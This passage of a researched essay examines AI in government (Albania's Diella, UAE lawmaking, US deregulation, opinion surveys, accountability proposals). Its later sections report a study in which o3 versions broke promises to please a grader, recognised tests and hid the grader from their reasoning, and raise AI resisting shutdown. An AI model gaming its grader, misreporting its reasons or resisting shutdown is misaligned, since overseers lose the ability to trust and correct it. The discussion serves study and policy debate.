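Prosecutors have meanwhile accused leaders of the agency that built Diella of rigging other tenders in return for kickbacks, and have charged its director and deputy director. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that nobody had been indicted by August and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The agency reports directly to Rama, as Anliker points out. Someone could still bribe the people who choose Diella's data and write its instructions, even though Diella itself cannot take bribes.

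Diella can't be held accountable either. When the actress Anila Bisha sued over the use of her face and voice for the avatar, she named the cabinet, the agency, a private company and Rama as defendants, according to DW. The government denies misusing her likeness.

### Drafting laws in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has announced a larger role for AI in lawmaking than any other country. In April 2025 its cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect all federal and local laws with court rulings and public services. In a statement published by the Dubai Media Office, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said the system would track the daily effects of laws and regularly suggest changes. Dubai Eye 103.8 reported that the government hoped to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Two months later, Sheikh Mohammed announced that a national AI system would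 be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025).

The drafting system was still in development in November 2026. The cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the government hoped to make it available in 2027 and that specialists would review its drafts (Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026)). The 70% is therefore still a target, and nobody has measured a result.

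Faster drafting is also a doubtful goal. Monti's government wrote its pension reform in a hurry and badly underestimated the number of *esodati*. A system that really could link laws to data on the people they affect might have caught the mistake, and that would be a better reason to build one than speed.

In December 2026 the government issued a decree-law on the use of AI in federal bodies. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) sums it up by saying that AI-generated decisions need human review. The details in Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026) are more complicated:

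- Federal bodies may use AI in making decisions without amending each law separately, but the AI may not replace an authority in exercising its discretion.
- The amount of human review depends on the risk and on how independently the system works, so officials may not have to approve every decision in advance.
- If AI played a substantial part in a decision with legal effects on somebody, the authority must tell that person. Existing rights of appeal continue to apply.
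- The law doesn't cover tools that only produce text, analysis or suggestions and cannot act on their own.

The last point could exclude a simple drafting assistant, although the planned system may have enough other functions to be covered. Under the decree, using AI also does not count as delegating authority. That settles who is legally responsible, but not who really makes the decisions if officials have to approve hundreds of AI decisions a day.

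The Emirates are also a poor test of how AI would fit into a democracy. Voters there choose only half the members of a national council whose role is mostly advisory, so the rulers, not an elected parliament, are handing the work to AI.

### Writing and cutting rules in the United States

Using AI to help eliminate federal rules is the closest of the current cases to real policymaking, because American agencies write these detailed rules under laws that Congress has passed. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led, wanted to use an AI tool to help eliminate half of about 200,000 federal rules by January 2026. The housing department had already run the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law several times.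 Most federal rules were still in force after the January 2026 target date.

The same month, ProPublica reported that the transportation department was planning to write rules with Google's Gemini and had already used it to draft one on aviation. The department wanted drafts within 30 days instead of months or years. Its top lawyer told staff they didn't need a perfect rule and said, "We want good enough." Some staff were alarmed because the department's rules keep aircraft and gas pipelines safe.

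Both reports relied on internal documents and on employees, many of them unnamed, so they are better evidence of what officials intended than of how much AI text has become law. An official still has to sign every rule. The agency must usually publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain its decision, and anyone the rule harms can sue. In 1983 the Supreme Court threw out the transportation department's repeal of a car safety rule because the department had not given adequate reasons.

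These safeguards assume that the reasons an agency publishes are the ones that persuaded its officials. *The Digital Gorilla* points out that agencies increasingly rely on AI to produce and interpret policy, while the legal standards for giving reasons still assume human officials. A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any rule after somebody has chosen it. Courts might then find it harder to tell whether anyone at the agency thought the matter through.

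### How far these cases are from a cabinet or a central bank

None of these systems has had anything like the authority of Monti's cabinet or the European Central Bank. Those that made binding decisions had very little discretion. Australian officials chose to average incomes, English ministers chose to hold grades down, and software applied those choices to hundreds of thousands of people. A central bank, by contrast, has to decide what to do when circumstances change, as the European Central Bank's governors did when energy prices jumped in 2022. The systems that help to make policy, in the Emirates and the United States, produce drafts that people accept or reject.

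We can therefore learn about errors, appeals and responsibility from these cases, but not about whether an AI system would carry out an unpopular reform or keep inflation low. They also suggest that how quickly a government abandons a bad system depends partly on whether the people harmed can see that others were affected too, and not only on whether they can appeal. English pupils all received their grades on the same morning, compared them with their friends' and protested together, whereas Robodebt's victims opened their letters at home over four years, and many assumed that the mistake was their own.

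## Whether people would accept AI in place of politicians

No AI system has yet governed a country, so the evidence on whether people would accept one comes from surveys and experiments. The answers depend heavily on what people are asked. In a 2021 poll, about 65% of Spanish respondents favoured replacing some members of parliament with AI. In a 2026 survey covering 69 countries, only 3.7% of respondents wanted an AI system to make their community's decisions.

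### Two European polls

In January 2019, researchers at Spain's IE University polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, a quarter of them preferred AI to politicians. The article first describes this as a preference for AI making policy decisions and later for AI guiding them, which is a very different role because ministers can ignore guidance.

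The university's 2021 poll found that about half of Europeans would replace some of their members of parliament with AI, ranging from about 45% in Germany and the Netherlands to 65% in Spain. König (2022) points out in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* that the question combined two proposals, having fewer members and giving their seats to AI. Someone who only wanted fewer politicians might have said yes.

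### Administration, advice and replacement in Germany

König asked about each role separately. The 1,115 respondents, aged 18 to 74, came from an online panel representative of the German population. They read a short text about AI with examples of it assisting or replacing professionals, and the survey asked them to bear in mind that the technology would probably improve. They then rated six uses of AI on a five-point scale:

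1. Routine administrative tasks
2. Complex administrative tasks
3. Informing political decisions, for example in ministries
4. Helping members of parliament to decide
5. Making decisions that politicians would otherwise make
6. Standing for election

Only routine administration scored above the middle of the scale on average. Support was lower for uses that gave AI more authority, and very low for the last two, although about 10% of respondents gave scores of three or higher. In the 2021 poll, nearly half of Germans seemed willing to give parliamentary seats to AI, so its wording probably inflated support a great deal.

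König also found that optimism about AI in general was by far the best predictor of support for using it in administration and advice. People's ideas about democracy mattered only when AI would replace politicians. Those who valued open disagreement and the chance to contest decisions were less willing to accept this, as were those with a populist view, who wanted politics to carry out a single will of the people. People who thought politics should deliver whatever most citizens currently want were more willing, as were those happy to leave politics to professional politicians.

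König found that people who wanted experts to govern were no keener than others on AI replacing politicians. This is surprising, because writers such as Sætra treat government by AI as a form of technocracy. König suggests that people who favour expert government have human experts in mind. If so, the popularity of human technocrats does not reliably predict how people would receive an AI system. The finding is not conclusive, since König measured technocratic views with only three questions, and one of them was weakly linked to support for AI when analysed separately.

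König found very little sign that Germans saw AI as the answer to their discontent with politics, and suggests that unhappy citizens may want more say for themselves instead. Diego Rubio, who directed the research centre behind the 2019 poll, by contrast thought its result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments.

König's respondents answered before the release of ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed since. But if general optimism about AI still matters as much for acceptance, the mood in the United States is unfavourable to it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one.

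*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), an experiment with 1,198 people, asked about AI in taxation, welfare and bail decisions. In 49.0% of the answers people wanted the government to use less AI, in 31.7% the same amount, and in 19.3% more. These percentages are not a simple poll of opinion, because different groups had first read different descriptions of how the government made these decisions, and some descriptions stressed problems such as dependence on AI. Still, the results suggest that many people are wary even of uses well short of replacing politicians.

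### Trusting a chatbot and being governed by one

AI can outscore politicians in trust polls without being widely trusted. *Un sondage l'affirme* (Chauvin, 2026) reports the French results of an Ipsos survey in 31 countries. In September 2026, 15% of French respondents trusted AI assistants, compared with 10% for ministers and 8% for politicians. Doctors scored 70% and scientists 63%, which makes human experts a far more trusted alternative to politicians than AI.

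A much higher figure comes from the Global Dialogues, a series of surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives the sample as 1,052 people in 68 countries. The Collective Intelligence Project's later summary says that 58% trust chatbots more than their representatives, but these figures don't show that, because some of the 58% may trust their representatives just as much.

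People also usually choose their own chatbot, whereas a government would choose one system for everybody. This difference could matter a great deal, because the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* found that people trusted their chatbots but not the companies that made them. A company supplying a government's AI would need some of that trust itself.

In 2026 several news reports said that people expected AI to treat them more fairly than a person would. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* traces the result to the Collective Intelligence Project, which asked respondents who would weigh their interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life. Almost 40% said an AI system, about 31% said a person, and the rest chose neither. Respondents were not asked whether AI should make the decision. CleanTechnica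 describes their answers as "trust" in an AI agent and as a preference for a person's "advice", although the question was about fairness.

The Collective Intelligence Project published its own account of the survey, the ninth round of the Global Dialogues, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. The account leaves out the fairness question but shows how much the answers varied with the role proposed for AI.

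| Statement about AI | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| It would weigh their interests more fairly than a person would | Almost 40% |
| It could make better decisions for them than elected representatives | 36.6% |
| They would prefer it to apply existing rules quickly rather than hold a longer meeting in person | 33.0% |
| They would be comfortable letting it represent their arguments | 26.6% |
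| The common ground it finds should become the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% |
| They would be comfortable letting it attend a meeting in their place | 9.5% |
| They would most like it to make community decisions for them | 3.7% |

The share of people who thought AI could decide better than their representatives was about ten times the share who wanted it to decide for them. Better results might not persuade those who don't want AI to decide. Even when asked to assume that AI decided more accurately than humans, 65.8% of respondents said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. This objection is about input legitimacy, or having a say, so better decisions cannot answer it.

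The 3.7% figure may exaggerate the opposition to AI, however, because most people did not want to delegate community decisions to anyone. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, and 49.7% chose to decide themselves with an AI system helping them understand the issues. Deciding for themselves is realistic at a village meeting but much less so for a national budget, which citizens already leave to representatives. Among the few who did want to delegate, people preferred a human to an AI by more than two to one.

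The project acknowledges that its sample doesn't represent any country's population. Participants joined through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and 67% were under 35. Such participants probably use AI more than average and may well view it more favourably. Even so, the share who thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives was no higher in 2026 than the nearly 38% in the round that Tech and Social Cohesion describes.

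### When the other party is in power

Most of these surveys compare AI with politicians in general, but people don't dislike all politicians equally. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) tested whether Americans are more willing to hand a decision to AI when the alternative is someone from the party they oppose. In the summer of 2024, they asked about 2,500 people whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's interest rate.

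President Trump had first appointed Jerome Powell, the bank's chair at the time, and President Biden had later reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link him to either party. Respondents were more willing to let AI set the rate after reading that a president from the opposing party had appointed Powell than after reading that one from their own party had. Doubts about Powell's competence cannot explain the difference, because his record was the same in both cases.

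Information like this can only affect people whose impression of Powell it changes. If it changed half the respondents' impressions and raised overall support by 10 percentage points, the effect among that half would be 20 points. DiGiuseppe and colleagues made this kind of adjustment and estimated that coming to see Powell as the other party's appointee raised support for AI by more than 45%. This is an increase in support, so it doesn't mean a majority wanted AI to set interest rates.

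The result resembles Gratton and Edenhofer's account of delegation as insurance, in which a majority gives a policy to experts to keep it away from its opponents. But the voters most willing to delegate to AI are those whose party is out of power. Only the party in power could delegate, and its own voters have the least reason to want it. After a change of government, the two groups of voters would switch positions, so support might not last even if the AI system performed well.

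The effect also depends on people seeing AI as less partisan than an appointee. That is plausible for a hypothetical system that nobody has chosen. If a Republican administration picked a real system and wrote its instructions, Democrats might trust it no more than they trust a Republican appointee.

### Letting an algorithm share out money

Unlike surveys about imagined decisions, the experiment in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) had real, though small, consequences for participants. They were recruited through the University of Hamburg, were almost all students, and earned €8.72 on average for 45 minutes. They collected tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired them and asked each whether a person or an algorithm should decide how to divide the pair's tokens.

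The person was an anonymous participant who had nothing to gain and was told only to make a fair decision. The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people in an earlier survey. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76% of those people had left the tokens alone and 22% had split them equally, so the algorithm chose those options with probabilities of 76% and 22%.

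Participants chose the algorithm in about 64% of cases. The researchers expected people to prefer it mainly when a human might be biased. To test this, they revealed in some sessions which of two paintings each person liked, since even a trivial difference in taste can lead people to favour their own group. This information did not affect whether participants chose the algorithm. Participants who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were somewhat more likely to choose a human, perhaps because they hoped a person would recognise what they had done.

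Participants were less pleased with the AI's decisions than their choice of decision-maker suggests. They rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than AI decisions for both fairness and satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for what each player had gained or lost. The difference is small, and for fairness it was not statistically distinguishable from zero in an alternative analysis. People who got the type of decision-maker they had chosen were no happier with the result than people who didn't.

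Inconsistency mattered more. Some decisions fitted no recognised idea of fairness, such as letting one player keep the winnings from a coin toss while splitting what the other had earned through effort. These decisions scored about 1.4 points lower for fairness, whether a person or the algorithm made them. The algorithm made them 13% of the time and people only 3%, because the algorithm handled each type of token separately. Chugunova and Luhan expect a better algorithm to overcome the lower ratings. But their estimate of the quarter-point gap already accounts for inconsistent decisions, so removing them would probably not close it.

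Participants were also choosing between one stranger's judgement and a system based on the views of several hundred people, which they may have seen as something like a vote. The comparison was therefore not purely between a human and a machine. An elected parliament combines many people's views too, so the result is weak evidence of whether participants would choose an algorithm over a parliament.

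### What the answers can predict

König surveyed Germans and the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed young internet users, with different questions and several years apart, but both groups were much more willing to let AI help with decisions than to let it make them. That pattern is a reasonable guide to how people would first react if a government announced a larger role for AI, but the percentages vary too much with the wording and the sample to predict that reaction.

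The surveys are a much weaker guide to what would happen next. Most of them measure opinion of a system that has never raised taxes or refused a benefit. Expert cabinets were also popular before they made such decisions. Italians quickly lost trust in Monti once his government cut pensions, and a poll in his first week would have given little warning of this. None of these studies asked people whether they would still support an AI system after it had cut their pension.

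More people might also accept AI in place of politicians than the surveys suggest. Texans became more supportive of the Houston school takeover once they heard about its early results, and New York families have long accepted school places assigned by software. The Collective Intelligence Project itself suspects that attitudes to delegation may change, and warns that letting AI decide could become the default. People might then live under AI decisions without having been asked whether they wanted to.

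## Which lessons carry over when the delegate is an AI system

Unelected experts got results partly because lenders believed they would not put votes first, their professional reputations depended on doing well, and parliament could usually remove them. An AI system has no reputation of its own and no seat in a cabinet, so a government that wanted the same results would have to get them another way. No AI system has yet held enough authority to show whether that is possible, so the comparison relies mostly on analogy, with some support from laboratory tests of AI models.

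### How far from politics an AI system would be

In financial crises, lenders rewarded governments for appointing technocrats but not for appointing politicians with similar training, which suggests that lenders valued distance from elections. An AI system has never run for office, but its distance from elections also depends on who trains it, who writes its instructions, and who can replace it. If the finance minister controls the instructions, lenders have little more reason to trust the system than to trust the minister.

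The signalling model of Alexiadou and colleagues shows why. In the earlier example, lenders could learn something from the appointment of a technocrat because the prime minister gave up a political benefit worth 0.3 to make it. A prime minister who installs an AI system that the party still controls gives up much less, perhaps 0.05. Even in calm conditions, lenders' confidence is worth more than that to both types of prime minister: 0.188 to the committed type and 0.094 to the other. Both would therefore install the system, and lenders would learn nothing from it.

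A law could protect the system from political interference by fixing its instructions and requiring a vote in parliament to change them. Governments protect central banks in much the same way. The protection would come from the law, which can protect a human governor just as well.

The company that trains the system would still have influence over it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that authority must be traceable from each decision back to the voters. On its account, a state breaks that chain if it relies on infrastructure it doesn't control and on a system trained on data it can't check, even if the supplier is domestic. By moving a decision away from its ministers, a government could therefore give a supplier's engineers more influence over it.

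### What would replace a career

In Alesina and Tabellini's model, officials work hard because good results make them look talented to colleagues and future employers. For an AI system, training has to provide the incentive. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intended, but it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Nobody can tell which it has learned as long as the grader rewards the right things.

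Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

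| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed its developers wanted something else. Across 14 coding tests, versions from later in training also followed the grader's perceived wishes more often on average, though the trend varied by test. The results show that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it thinks will score well, but not how often a finished product would behave this way, because none of these versions had received safety training.

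Human delegates also work for whoever is judging them. Flint's emergency managers balanced the accounts the state was watching and neglected the water. But an official's reputation still depends on results after the appointment, whereas a model's training grader may be absent once the model is in use. Højmark and colleagues expect this kind of model to be least reliable when supervision is missing or flawed. A goal that outsiders can measure therefore matters at least as much for an AI system as for a central banker. Developers could score a model's inflation forecasts more or less objectively, but to score the fairness of its pension reform, they would have to decide what is fair, and the model would learn their view of fairness.

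### One mistake, many times over

Suppose 100 benefit offices each handle 1,000 claims, and each office has a 5% chance of misreading a new rule. On average, five offices will misread it and 5,000 people will be harmed. If one AI system handles all 100,000 claims with the same 5% chance of misreading the rule, the average is still 5,000, but there is a 95% chance that nobody is harmed and a 5% chance that all 100,000 people are.

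With a single system, one correction fixes every future decision, but a mistake may be harder to notice. When offices disagree, a claimant can point to a neighbour whom another office treated correctly. A single system offers no such comparison, and Robodebt's victims often assumed that the error was their own. Engin and colleagues describe how a welfare system can make decisions that each look defensible on appeal but together disadvantage one group. Nobody will see that pattern unless someone is responsible for reviewing the decisions as a whole.

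Human experts also make mistakes together, as most central banks did in 2021 when they expected inflation to fade. But members of an interest rate committee can disagree, and some may change their minds before others do. Copies of one AI model would not provide the same range of judgments, and if several countries used that model, their central banks could all make the same error at the same time.

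### Taking the decision back

Italian parties could drop Monti and Draghi because they had other people ready to govern. An AI system is also easy to switch off when a replacement is ready. England's exam regulator could abandon its grading model within days because it already had teachers' predictions to use instead.

After twenty years of automated decisions there might be no such replacement. Experienced officials would have retired, and younger ones would never have learned to decide a difficult case. Parliament could still legally take the decisions back, but it would have nobody with the skill to make them. Engin and colleagues warn that systems built into benefits, policing or public health can limit what later governments are able to do. No study has measured how quickly a state loses this kind of skill, but there is related evidence from Italian towns, where mayors who pushed out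 experienced officials saw more public contracts run over budget.

A government could reduce the danger by having officials decide a random sample of cases themselves. If an agency handles a million claims a year, a 2% sample would give staff 20,000 cases to practise on and show how often they disagree with the software. The agency would have to pay for this every year, even when it seemed unnecessary, so the sample would be an obvious target for budget cuts.

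A prime minister leaves office when parliament withdraws its support, but a very capable AI system may be able to resist being shut down. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that people need the technical ability to shut down an AI system as well as the legal right. Researchers do not yet know whether developers can guarantee that ability for such a capable system.

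### What an AI system could do better

Before giving an AI system authority over policy, a government could test it on thousands of past or invented cases, such as debt crises, and reject it if it did badly. Voters and parliaments have never been able to examine a human candidate for prime minister so thoroughly.

Auditors could also rerun an AI system's decisions with one fact changed, if the government keeps the exact version of the system and the information it used. In the Dutch childcare scandal, they could have changed an applicant's nationality and seen whether the risk score rose. An official who denies having considered nationality may be mistaken or lying, and auditors can't rerun the official's decision to check. Caputo cites research suggesting that algorithms can improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, and that they are often easier to explain and correct than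 people.

An AI system could also consult far more people. Monti's hurried pension reform overlooked many of the *esodati*. A system that could read a message from every worker who had signed an exit agreement might have found the problem without months of talks. Large consultations already strain human agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that changing one number, the American limit on fine particle pollution, recently took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments.

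Some people also find it hard to take part in consultations because they don't know the expected vocabulary. In a chapter that Pournaras and colleagues summarise, Sharoff suggests that AI could explain official language to these people and help them turn their own experience into an argument. Sharoff warns that it could also introduce bias or false information.

Finally, an AI system has no party to reward and no later career to protect. It cannot run for president afterwards, as Fischer and Isărescu did, or hope for a job in the industry it regulates. It also never gets tired or resigns in the middle of a crisis.

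These advantages are serious, and a government that ignored them could fail its citizens. Engin and colleagues, who would leave many decisions to humans, accept that refusing to use a system that would clearly improve people's lives also harms the public. But some are smaller than they look. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a test and choose the answer they predict the testers want, so a good score before use may be misleading. Being consulted also doesn't give people power. Italian unions got a better deal from Dini because they could call a strike, whereas an AI system could read every worker's message and still act on none of them.

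### Sætra's defence and Danaher's objection

Sætra tests the case for AI government with a thought experiment about a "magical decision box" that makes better policy than people can. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental values, and finding out what those values are is the first purpose of politics.
2. It should carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
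3. In some areas, AI can find those policies better than people can.
4. In those areas, AI should make policy.

Under the proposal Sætra examines, people would still decide what kind of society they want, and the AI system would work out how to get there. Sætra considers five objections: people may need political activity to live well, government may lose legitimacy without their participation, machines perhaps shouldn't make decisions that affect human lives, citizens would be unable to follow the system's reasoning, and perhaps nobody would be accountable for the results. Sætra concludes that none of these defeats the proposal, provided that people set the goals, keep control of the system and have a backup.

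Those conditions assume away much of the difficulty. A backup requires people who still know how to govern. The proposal also needs a clear line between goals and means, which Sætra admits is difficult to draw because technical questions are political too. Even if everybody in Italy agreed that pensions should be affordable and fair, they would still disagree about whether today's workers or tomorrow's should pay. Pournaras and colleagues point out that no established science can determine which goal a government should optimise. If the AI system makes that choice, it is no longer limited to choosing the means.

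The philosopher John Danaher developed the objection about opaque rule in a 2016 article on the "threat of algocracy". Danaher started from the premise that public decisions need more than good results, and that the people affected should be able to take part in making them and understand the reasons for them. An algorithm may produce better decisions by reasoning in ways that people can't follow. Danaher separated this problem from the worry about companies and governments secretly collecting people's data. Stricter privacy laws could address secret collection, but they would not make the algorithm's reasoning easier to follow. Danaher doubted that societies would either resist such systems or adapt to them in a way that preserved real participation.

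In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) agrees that opacity damages legitimacy even when decisions are correct, because people who never learn the reason for a decision will see it as arbitrary. But Abiri thinks the government could address this without explaining every step of every calculation. It could publish what the system is meant to do, send a short letter giving reasons for high-stakes decisions, and guarantee that someone will review the case.

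Most voters can't follow a central bank's forecasts either, and they accept its decisions partly because other economists can check the forecasts and publicly point out errors. Danaher's objection is therefore fairly weak against a system that independent experts understand, but much stronger if nobody understands it. Abiri's letters of reasons would help only if they gave the real reasons for a decision.

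### Proposals for limiting the delegation

Caputo's 2025 paper takes four main rules from American administrative law:

- **A stated purpose.** Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, so a grant of power to AI should also have a definite goal.
- **Clear permission for major questions.** An agency needs explicit approval from Congress before it decides something of great importance. Some decisions, such as those about autonomous weapons, might need human design or close human supervision.
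- **True reasons.** A court can check that an agency considered the evidence and gave its actual reasons, even if the judges can't tell whether the decision was right.
- **Public comment.** People whom a rule affects can object before it takes effect, and the agency has to respond.

The requirement to give true reasons may be the hardest rule to apply to AI. Caputo hopes researchers will be able to learn more about a model's motives from its written reasoning or internal workings than a court ever learns about an official's. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal grader-pleasing, two versions of o3 acted to please the grader in 39% to 42% of cases but mentioned the grader in only 30% to 32%. So the written reasoning at least sometimes left out what the model was responding to.

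In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo argues that governments need more expertise to deal with new technology, but that this expertise makes them harder for courts, legislators and the public to oversee. He calls this the "capability-accountability trap" and thinks AI could help governments escape it. Agencies would use AI to do their work, while courts and citizens would use it to search long records and test the assumptions behind a decision. The goal is a "scrutable" state, in which outsiders can understand why the government acted and who was responsible.

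Three legal changes would support this. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, versions and test results. An update that changed how a system applied a rule would count as a change to the rule and require the same public procedure. Courts would defer to an agency only if it had properly audited its AI. The rule about updates is especially useful because a routine software update could otherwise change policy for millions of people without a vote. These changes already have a practical use, since American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact.

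Engin and colleagues would rule out some delegation altogether. They develop the "non-delegable core", an idea Zeynep Engin and David Hand proposed in 2025, which covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully spell out in advance. A person must take part in making each of these decisions, not just review the system's output afterwards. The argument depends on having somebody whom others can sanction or remove. Software cannot bear responsibility in that way, so the argument would hold even if AI made better decisions than people.

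They answer three objections. The first is that the system's decisions may seem to be human decisions already if people write its rules. They reply that rules written in advance don't cover the cases at issue. The second is that another AI system could check the system, but this would lengthen the chain without ending it in a responsible person. The toughest is that a good AI system may be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and challenge. They concede this but reply that these advantages improve what the system does without settling who answers for it.

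That reply is convincing for a decision to imprison somebody, but the criteria cover far more, because every tax and parking fine uses coercive power. Engin and colleagues leave the boundary in particular fields to later work. Requiring a person to be involved also guarantees little, as the Dutch childcare scandal showed. Engin and colleagues recognise the further danger that people find it harder to overrule a system as it improves. An official who has seen the system get 999 decisions right will probably approve the next one without much thought.

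AI companies have not solved this problem in their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that it is unclear which important decisions they will always reserve for people. Anthropic, for example, is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as AI takes over more of its research, but has not said which. The paper suggests that companies should also disclose how they ensure that human approvers form their own judgement.

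The proposals disagree about whether AI can help supervise AI. Caputo wants overseers to use it because they can't keep up otherwise. Engin and colleagues also accept automated monitoring but insist that a person judge the result. Rost doubts that either arrangement would work with a system far more capable than its overseers. He thinks political theory has always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Tucker's tests for an independent agency rest on the same assumption, since they require outside experts who can judge its work.

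Rost applies six tests to a hypothetical superintelligent authority, one far beyond human ability, and finds that it fails four for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by limiting the system's scope and helping society cope if it broke down. The other two are harder to fix. Citizens could not follow the authority's reasons, and they would remain permanently in its power, however kindly it treated them. Courts, parliaments and auditors normally check a government in different ways, so one can succeed where another fails. But they all need to understand what the government is doing, so a system they could not understand would weaken all of them at once.

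This argument is about a system that no government uses. Failing any one of the six tests is enough to reject a proposal, although Rost accepts that existing agencies don't pass all six perfectly. The argument gives little reason to reject an AI system whose work experts can still check, but it supports deciding in advance how the arrangement would end if they no longer could.

### The November 2026 dispute

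By late 2026 the leaders of AI companies were arguing publicly about whether to hand decisions to superintelligent AI. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. In their view, once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it becomes irrational or even unethical for people to keep control. They compare this to letting self-driving cars take over once statistics show that they are safer.

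The article also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February 2026 that where lives or safety were at stake, people would "really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Other executives defended human control. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had given a lecture in October about a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines would displace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think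 the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, and presented it as his own opinion.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an anonymous AI developer who fits Ball's description. The developer did not want people to lose control but saw no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and thought losing control was much better than everybody dying. Teslo criticizes this attitude.

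Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished governing from completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He wrote that society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or secure.

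Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with him about the slogans. The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). Axios, which published both of Mills's articles, stood by its reporting.

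The named executives disagree less than the headlines suggested. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month, and none of them publicly defended government by AI. The case for handing over authority came mostly from unnamed employees, and how many hold that view and exactly what they would hand over are unclear. Their comparison with cars is weak for politics because a passenger chooses the destination and everybody agrees that fewer crashes are better, whereas people who vote on a budget disagree about what it should achieve. Amodei's distinction between completing a task and governing deals with this, but it leaves unclear where one ends and the other begins, and many public decisions are partly both.

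### Four decisions

An interest rate, a benefit claim, a pension age and an emergency budget show how much the answer depends on the decision.

| Decision | Can outsiders check the result? | What one repeated mistake could do | Role that suits AI now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting an interest rate | Mostly, after a year or more | Cause inflation or a recession | Published advice to the committee |
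| Deciding a benefit claim | Yes, against the law and the person's records | Harm thousands of people in the same way | Approve clear claims and leave refusals to officials |
| Raising the pension age | The savings, but not the fairness | Upset the plans of a generation | Calculation and consultation |
| Writing an emergency budget | Only partly, because every crisis differs | Make a crisis worse | Quick estimates for ministers |

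Setting an interest rate is the most promising decision within a mandate to delegate to an AI system. The goal is clear, the results are public, and there is essentially one instrument. The law could even specify Rogoff's conservative central banker exactly, for example by telling the system to weigh inflation four times as heavily as the public does. A government can only guess how much a human candidate dislikes inflation.

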